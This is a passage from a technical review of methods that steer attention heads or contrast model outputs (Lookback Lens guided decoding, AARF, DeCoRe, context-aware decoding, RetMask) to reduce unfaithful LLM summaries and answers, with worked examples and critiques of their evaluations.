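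The new method samples eight continuations and uses the lookback ratio to select one. It reduced the number of unfaithful XSum summaries from 510 with greedy decoding to 414. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of sampling from the effect of selection. A baseline that picked one of the eight continuations at random would have done so. Results from the weaker classifiers partly make up for the lack of that baseline. On XSum they did no better than greedy decoding, so the gain there seems to come from good selection. On NQ every classifier in the table beat greedy decoding by at least 1.3 points, so part of the 3-point gain may have little to do with the lookback ratio.

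The hidden-state classifier scored very well on held-out windows from its own task but did not help with summaries of different articles. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the change of dataset caused this failure, but it is also consistent with the suspicion that near-copies had inflated the classifier's earlier scores.

Guided decoding doesn't change any heads, so its success doesn't show that the heads cause errors. The larger entailment model does equally well on XSum and NQ using only the text. Any scorer that ranks faithful passages above unfaithful ones should work, whatever it measures.

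The method also fails when none of the eight continuations is faithful. If the model samples a faithful continuation 30% of the time, the chance of at least one in eight is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. If it does so only 2% of the time, the chance is 15%. The method therefore suits errors that the model makes only some of the time, and it can do little when the model nearly always makes the same mistake. Even when one of the eight is faithful, the classifier still has to rank it first.

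The length of the continuations affected the score on XSum, which was 53.2 with four tokens, 58.6 with eight and 57.7 with sixteen. On NQ the score stayed between 74.2 and 75.4. When Chuang and colleagues transferred the classifier to the 13B model without retraining, the XSum score improved by 3.2 points, a third of the gain on the 7B model. The classifier brought no significant improvement when both the model and the task changed, from summaries to questions.

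### Amplifying copying heads and damping MLP layers

AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN), the companion to the ReDeEP detector, changes the heads' output during generation. For each token, Sun and colleagues compare the detector's score with a threshold $\tau$. If the score is at or below $\tau$, the model continues as normal. If it is higher, they multiply the output of the chosen copying heads by a number above 1 and the output of the chosen late MLP layers by a number below 1, and the model picks the token from the adjusted logits. The two factors were 5 and 0.2 on RAGTruth, and 2 and 0.5 on Dolly (AC).

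The Google example shows why this can work. The model writes "1998" if the copying heads add 1 to the logit of "2001" and the MLP layers add 2 to the logit of "1998". After the adjustment, the heads add 5 and the MLP layers add 0.4, so the model writes "2001" if the rest of the model does not react to the change. The adjustment also corrects the other two cases in that example. In one, the heads' contribution rises from 3 to 15 and the MLP layers' falls from 4 to 0.8. In the other, the heads' contribution rises from 2.4 to 12 and the MLP layers' falls from 2.6 to 0.52. A corrected answer therefore doesn't show whether weak copying, strong memory or both caused the error.

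The method can also make answers worse. If the heads have copied a year from the wrong paragraph, AARF amplifies the wrong year. If an MLP layer was converting a copied phrase into the word the question asks for, AARF weakens that layer's contribution. The chosen heads may also include copy-suppression heads, because the copying score ignores the sign of the trace. Multiplying such a head's output by five would make the source's words even less likely. Checking the sign of each chosen head's trace before using AARF would help identify these heads.

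The scale of the scores also needs checking. In the token-level settings for Llama-2-7B, the attention part of the detector's score must lie between -0.2 and 0.2, and the MLP scores are so small that Sun and colleagues multiplied them by 100,000 to plot them. Without rescaling, the total would almost never reach 0.4, the threshold they used for this model, so the code presumably rescales both parts first.

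To test AARF, they had GPT-4o compare answers with and without it and choose the more truthful one. They show the number of wins in a chart and conclude that AARF reduces hallucinations "to a certain extent". This evaluation has three problems:

* **Labels.** The prompt presented the two answers as "AARF" and "Baseline", always in that order. A judge may well expect a baseline to be the weaker answer.
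* **Ties.** The prompt said that ties were generally not needed, so GPT-4o probably picked a winner in some pairs that were equally good.
* **Relative scoring.** An answer can win while still contradicting the source. The wins don't show how many unfaithful answers became faithful.

Neutral labels in random order would fix the first problem, and counting unsupported statements in each answer would fix the other two. The experiment also doesn't test amplifying random heads from the same layers, changing only the heads, or changing only the MLP layers. Without these tests, we can't attribute a gain to the copying heads.

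### Contrasting with a masked copy of the model

DeCoRe uses the masked model as an example of what to avoid. Gema, Jin and colleagues run the intact model and a copy with its top retrieval heads masked on the same text, then combine the two predictions for the next token:

$$p(x) \propto \exp\left[(1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \alpha \log p_{\text{masked}}(x)\right] = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)^{1+\alpha}}{p_{\text{masked}}(x)^{\alpha}}$$

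The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the contrast. The contrast raises a word's score if masking the heads makes the word less likely, and lowers it if masking makes the word more likely. The table works through the Google example with $\alpha = 1$, treating all other words as one.

| | "2001" (source) | "1998" (memory) | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Masked model | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
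| Score | 0.45²/0.10 = 2.03 | 0.50²/0.85 = 0.29 | 0.05²/0.05 = 0.05 |
| Final probability | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The intact model would have written "1998", and the contrast changes the answer to "2001". The masked model differs so much from the intact one here that any weight above about 0.05 would be enough.

DeCoRe can correct an error when the masked heads have raised the right word's probability, but not enough to make it the top prediction. In the example, the intact model already gave "2001" a probability of 0.45, most of which came from those heads. If they had contributed nothing, for instance because they attended to the first token of the input, the intact and masked models would have made the same prediction. The formula would then have returned the intact model's probabilities unchanged, leaving the error in place.

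#### The entropy-based weight

A fixed weight can make a correct answer wrong. Suppose a document states that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, and the model has also memorized this. The intact model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.90 and "Krakow" 0.05, while the masked model gives them 0.85 and 0.001. With a weight of 1, "Warsaw" scores 0.95 and "Krakow" scores 2.5, so the model writes "Krakow". Dividing by the masked model's probability favors unlikely words whose probability is even lower in the masked model.

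Gema, Jin and colleagues therefore set the weight at each token to the entropy of the intact model's prediction:

$$\alpha = -\sum_x p_{\text{base}}(x) \ln p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

Entropy is near zero when the model is almost certain and rises as the probability spreads over more words. In the Google example it is 0.86, so the contrast is nearly as strong as before. In the Warsaw example it is 0.39 if the remaining 0.05 of probability belongs to a single word, and "Warsaw" remains about four times as likely as "Krakow".

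The same rule also leaves confident mistakes uncorrected. Suppose the intact model gives the wrong answer, "1998", a probability of 0.90 and the correct answer, "2001", 0.10, while the masked model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. A weight of 1 would barely reverse the order, but the entropy gives a weight of only 0.33, so "1998" stays well ahead.

The rule depends on uncertain answers being wrong more often. On MuSiQue questions with documents, correct answers had an average entropy of 0.28 and wrong ones 0.33. Without documents, the figures were 0.32 and 0.44. The gap is in the expected direction, but it is small when the model has a document, which is where DeCoRe is most useful. Gema, Jin and colleagues also report that a regression of correctness on entropy had a fit of 0.98 out of 1. This would mean that entropy separates right from wrong answers almost perfectly, which is hard to reconcile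 with these averages.

#### Results, and the choice of heads

The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It includes context-aware decoding, an earlier method that uses the same kind of contrast but compares against the intact model run without the document instead of the masked copy.

| Task | Plain decoding | DeCoRe | Context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, factual consistency | 47.6 | 66.1 | 67.2 |
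| NQ-Swap, altered document | 60.6 | 66.1 | 74.2 |
| NQ-Open, unaltered document | 69.7 | 70.7 | 69.8 |
| MuSiQue, direct answer | 58.8 | 62.0 | 57.9 |
| MuSiQue, step by step | 69.8 | 74.5 | 73.0 |

The DeCoRe figures for the first three tasks use whichever number of masked heads, between 10 and 100, scored best on each task. This makes the method look better than it is if the researchers chose the number using the same questions they scored it on. The best settings for different tasks also conflict. The last column of the next table shows the share of prompts for which the model followed every checkable instruction.

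| Copy used for the contrast | XSum | NQ-Swap | NQ-Open | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 60.6 | 69.7 | 70.2 |
| 10 retrieval heads masked | 57.5 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 68.4 |
| 90 retrieval heads masked | 66.1 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 59.9 |
| 10 random heads masked | 51.4 | 59.7 | 69.3 | 68.5 |
| 90 random heads masked | 59.0 | 59.6 | 68.6 | 59.6 |

No setting is best for every task. Masking 90 retrieval heads gives the most consistent summaries but loses 10 points on instructions, while masking 10 gives the best answers to questions but about half the gain on summaries. A user with a mixed workload has to choose one setting.

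On NQ-Swap, contrasting the full model with a copy that had ten retrieval heads masked gained 5.5 points over plain decoding, while using a copy with ten random heads masked did slightly worse than plain decoding. This is good evidence that the retrieval heads carry the document's answer. On XSum, using a copy with 90 random heads masked gained 11.4 points, about 60% of the gain with retrieval heads masked, so most of the improvement in summaries seems to come from contrasting with any damaged model.

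#### Why removing the document can work better

Context-aware decoding beat DeCoRe by 8 points on NQ-Swap. The order was the same for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, where plain decoding scored 76.1, DeCoRe 79.8 and context-aware decoding 84.7. DeCoRe probably does worse because its masked copy still uses the document to some extent. In the masking tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct still answered 42.9% of NQ-Swap questions correctly with ten retrieval heads off. In those cases the masked copy also favours the document's answer, so the formula penalises that answer. Context-aware decoding instead uses a run without the document, which has no access to the altered name. The contrast therefore captures everything the document contributes, through whichever heads or MLP layers.

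The advantage disappears on NQ-Open, where the documents are accurate. The model can answer some of those questions from memory. For these, the run without the document gives the right answer a high probability, and the contrast then penalises that answer.

The gains also suggest how many errors occur because the document's answer influences the model too weakly. On NQ-Swap, DeCoRe removed about one in seven of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's errors, and context-aware decoding removed about one in three. These are net figures, because each method may also have made some correct answers wrong. In the repaired cases, the document must already have been pushing the model towards its answer. In the remaining errors, the model may never have picked up the document's answer, or the contrast may have been too weak to change the outcome. These results can't distinguish between the two.

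Context-aware decoding is simpler because it doesn't require finding any heads, and head-based methods should have to beat it as a baseline on questions about a separate document. It needs a document to remove, but DeCoRe works without one, and raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on MemoTrap, which tests resistance to memorised phrases, from 65.9 to 74.1.

#### Small gains on questions without a document

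Gema, Jin and colleagues also tested DeCoRe on questions the model must answer from memory. With the entropy-based weight, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score fell from 56.6 to 56.4 on TriviaQA, rose from 26.6 to 26.9 on PopQA (questions about less well-known people and things) and stayed at 29.0 on NQ without documents. With a fixed weight, it rose by 0.2 to 0.4 points on each. The researchers suggest that retrieval heads help move information from the question to the answer, and that DeCoRe makes use of this.

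Such small changes could easily be noise, so they don't need that kind of explanation. They are also what the formula predicts if retrieval heads matter little for recalling facts, because the intact and masked models then give similar predictions and the contrast mostly cancels out. The results give some support to the view that these heads specialise in reading, but they don't show that DeCoRe improves memory. Masking 90 heads in the copy lowered the TriviaQA score to 52.3, so a stronger contrast does harm here.

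The gain was larger on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 44.6% to 53.0%. Much of this gain seems to come from the model declining to answer less often. The share of questions it declined fell from 43.9% to 38.7%, and the share of truthful answers fell slightly. Among the questions it did answer, the truthful and informative share rose only from 60.0% to 61.5%.

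### Training on the contrast

RetMask, from January 2026, makes the contrast part of the model's training, so that nothing extra has to run during generation. As *From Interpretability to Performance* describes, the procedure has four steps:

1. Find the retrieval heads with Wu and colleagues' needle test, and mask them by zeroing their part of the layer's output matrix. This covered 40 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 79 in Qwen3-8B.
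2. Take about 294,000 prompts from real conversations between people and chatbots, and discard the original responses.
3. Generate two new responses to each prompt, one from the intact model and one from the masked model.
4. Train the intact model to prefer its own response to the masked model's.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train a model on pairs of better and worse responses. If $y_w$ is the intact model's response, $y_l$ the masked model's, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before training, the loss for one pair is

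$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 1 and training doubles the probability of the first response and halves that of the second, the loss falls to 0.22.

No person or judge model checks either response, so the pairs don't depend on human criteria. The preferred response is whatever the intact model wrote, which isn't necessarily correct.

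#### How the masked model's responses go wrong

In one of the researchers' three examples, a user asked for an introduction to Chengdu Push Biotechnology, a chemical company, and supplied its address. The masked model wrote that "Chengdu is a major chemical hub", left out the company's name and shortened the street from "Wuke West Second Road" to "Wuke Road". In another, the user asked the model to score a story and answer in a fixed format. The intact model followed the format and gave 20 out of 100, while the masked model invented its own fields and gave 90.

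The third was a multiple-choice question about two kinds of network routing table. The masked model chose D, then wrote that the right answer wasn't on the list, and finally offered a reworded version of B. The intact model chose B throughout, which is also wrong. The correct choice is A, that the forwarding table takes its content from the routing table. Training on this pair therefore rewards a consistent but wrong answer.

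The first example is a contextual hallucination in which the source is only one sentence long. The prompts averaged 64 tokens, so retrieval heads matter for short inputs as well as long documents. When other heads were masked, the model kept the company's name and address, and the researchers say they saw it lose names only when they masked retrieval heads. They don't count how often each kind of failure occurred.

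The researchers found that masking too many heads made responses collapse into repetition, and training against such text would teach the model little about reading. With more than 60 heads masked, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored below 0.1 on a set of maths problems. They recommend masking 30 to 50 heads in this model, enough to cause errors without reducing the text to repetition.

#### Gains on long documents

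The researchers tested the trained models on HELMET, a benchmark of seven kinds of long-document task. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 128,000 tokens, the longest setting. Each row after the first corresponds to a different source of rejected responses.

| Source of the rejected responses | Average | Citing sources | Re-ranking passages | Summaries | Simple lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
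| No extra training | 46.40 | 3.09 | 13.73 | 27.81 | 95.13 |
| Retrieval heads masked (RetMask) | 48.68 | 5.25 | 18.16 | 33.45 | 95.44 |
| Same number of other heads masked | 47.19 | 3.45 | 11.38 | 34.62 | 96.69 |
| A smaller model | 47.53 | 4.22 | 13.44 | 33.12 | 94.19 |

The average rose by 2.28 points with RetMask and by 0.79 when the rejected responses came from a model with other heads masked, so about two thirds of the gain depends on the choice of heads. The gains specific to retrieval heads are in citing sources and re-ranking passages. The paper highlights a 70% improvement in citing sources, but this starts from a score of 3 out of 100, so the trained model is still poor at the task. Summaries improved by 5 to 7 points in all three versions, so retrieval heads had no special role in the task closest to everyday unfaithful summarising. Scores on simple lookup were already near the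 maximum.

The gain also depends on the amount of data, and it shrank from 2.28 to 0.49 with about 10,000 pairs. Training on the intact model's responses alone, as ordinary examples, lowered the average from 46.40 to 37.34, so the model benefited from the comparison and not from repeating its own answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment with prompts from WildChat, a second collection of conversations, the average rose to 48.83, compared with 47.34 for the version with other heads masked.

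Other models gained less. Qwen3-8B rose from 44.73 to 45.62, and the version with other heads masked reached 45.48. The paper reports two averages for a control with random heads masked, 45.86 and 45.37, but the seven task scores for that control average 44.89, so it isn't clear whether it beat RetMask. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct gained 1.8 points on texts of 8,000 tokens and 0.6 at 64,000. The researchers trained and evaluated each version once, so differences of a few tenths of a point are unreliable.

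They attribute the variation to how concentrated the retrieval scores are. In Llama-3.1 a few heads have high scores, so masking them does a lot of damage. In Qwen3 and Olmo-3-Instruct the scores are more spread out, and the remaining heads can compensate for the masked ones. This explanation is plausible but rests on three or four models.

In Llama-3.1, the training raised the average retrieval score of the 40 masked heads by 0.051 and that of the other heads by 0.001. This is the best evidence among the steering methods that the heads themselves can improve. But the heads may not have caused the model's earlier errors, because strengthening a working part can also make up for a weakness elsewhere. HELMET's scores also measure overall performance on each task and don't count unfaithful statements. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) addressed faithfulness more directly. *From Interpretability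 to Performance* reports that they used head masking to make long answers to questions more faithful, with supervised fine-tuning in place of DPO.

### Costs and side effects

| Method | Preparation | Extra work during generation |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens guided decoding | 1,000 to 2,000 labelled responses | 64 tokens generated for every 8 kept |
| AARF | Labelled data to choose heads, layers and threshold | A detector score for every token, with an adjustment when it is high |
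| DeCoRe | Needle tests, and a choice of how many heads to mask | A second run, with masked heads, for every token |
| Context-aware decoding | None beyond choosing a weight | A second run, without the document, for every token |
| RetMask | At most about 110 to 230 GPU hours for an 8B model | None |

The RetMask figure combines two hours to find the heads, 12 to 36 hours to generate responses, and up to a day of training on four or eight GPUs. The first four methods need extra computation for every answer, so RetMask needs less computation in total for a model in heavy use.

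Gema, Jin and colleagues tried to reduce the computation DeCoRe needs on Llama-3-70B-Instruct by replacing the masked copy with a smaller model. This version scored below plain decoding on XSum consistency (59.6 against 61.3) and slightly below it on NQ-Swap. The share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction fell from 77.5% to 61.4%. The smaller model differs from the large one in many ways besides its use of the document, and contrasting the two amplifies all of these differences.

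DeCoRe lowered the 8B model's score on following instructions at every setting, and by similar amounts whether retrieval heads or random heads were masked. The drop therefore comes mainly from contrasting with a damaged model. The 70B model improved slightly at its best setting, from 77.5% to 78.6%. RetMask's training pairs include failures to follow a requested format, so the training might help with instructions, but the researchers did not run a dedicated test.

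**Fluency and general ability.** DeCoRe barely changed the overlap between XSum summaries and the reference summaries, with ROUGE-L falling from 19.9 to 19.5. Guided decoding left the general MT-Bench score unchanged at 5.10. AARF boosts some heads fivefold, which could plausibly make a model repeat the source's words or write awkwardly, but Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o judge its answers only for truthfulness. RetMask lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 0.71 to 0.68 on a coding test and by 0.01 on maths and general knowledge, but raised it from 0.25 to 0.33 on hard science questions. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct lost 0.04 on maths. The RetMask researchers conclude that general ability is largely intact, which is fair, though the small losses may be real.

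**False documents.** None of these methods checks whether the document is right. Sun and colleagues assume that it is, and AARF weakens the stored knowledge that could have contradicted a false statement. On NQ-Swap, a model scores by repeating the wrong name in the document, so Llama-3-8B-Instruct's scores of 66.1 with DeCoRe and 74.2 with context-aware decoding are rates of repeating a falsehood. The method with the higher score is therefore more easily misled by a false document. Gema, Jin and colleagues warn that someone could use DeCoRe to produce convincing but misleading text from false documents, and advise caution in clinical and legal work.
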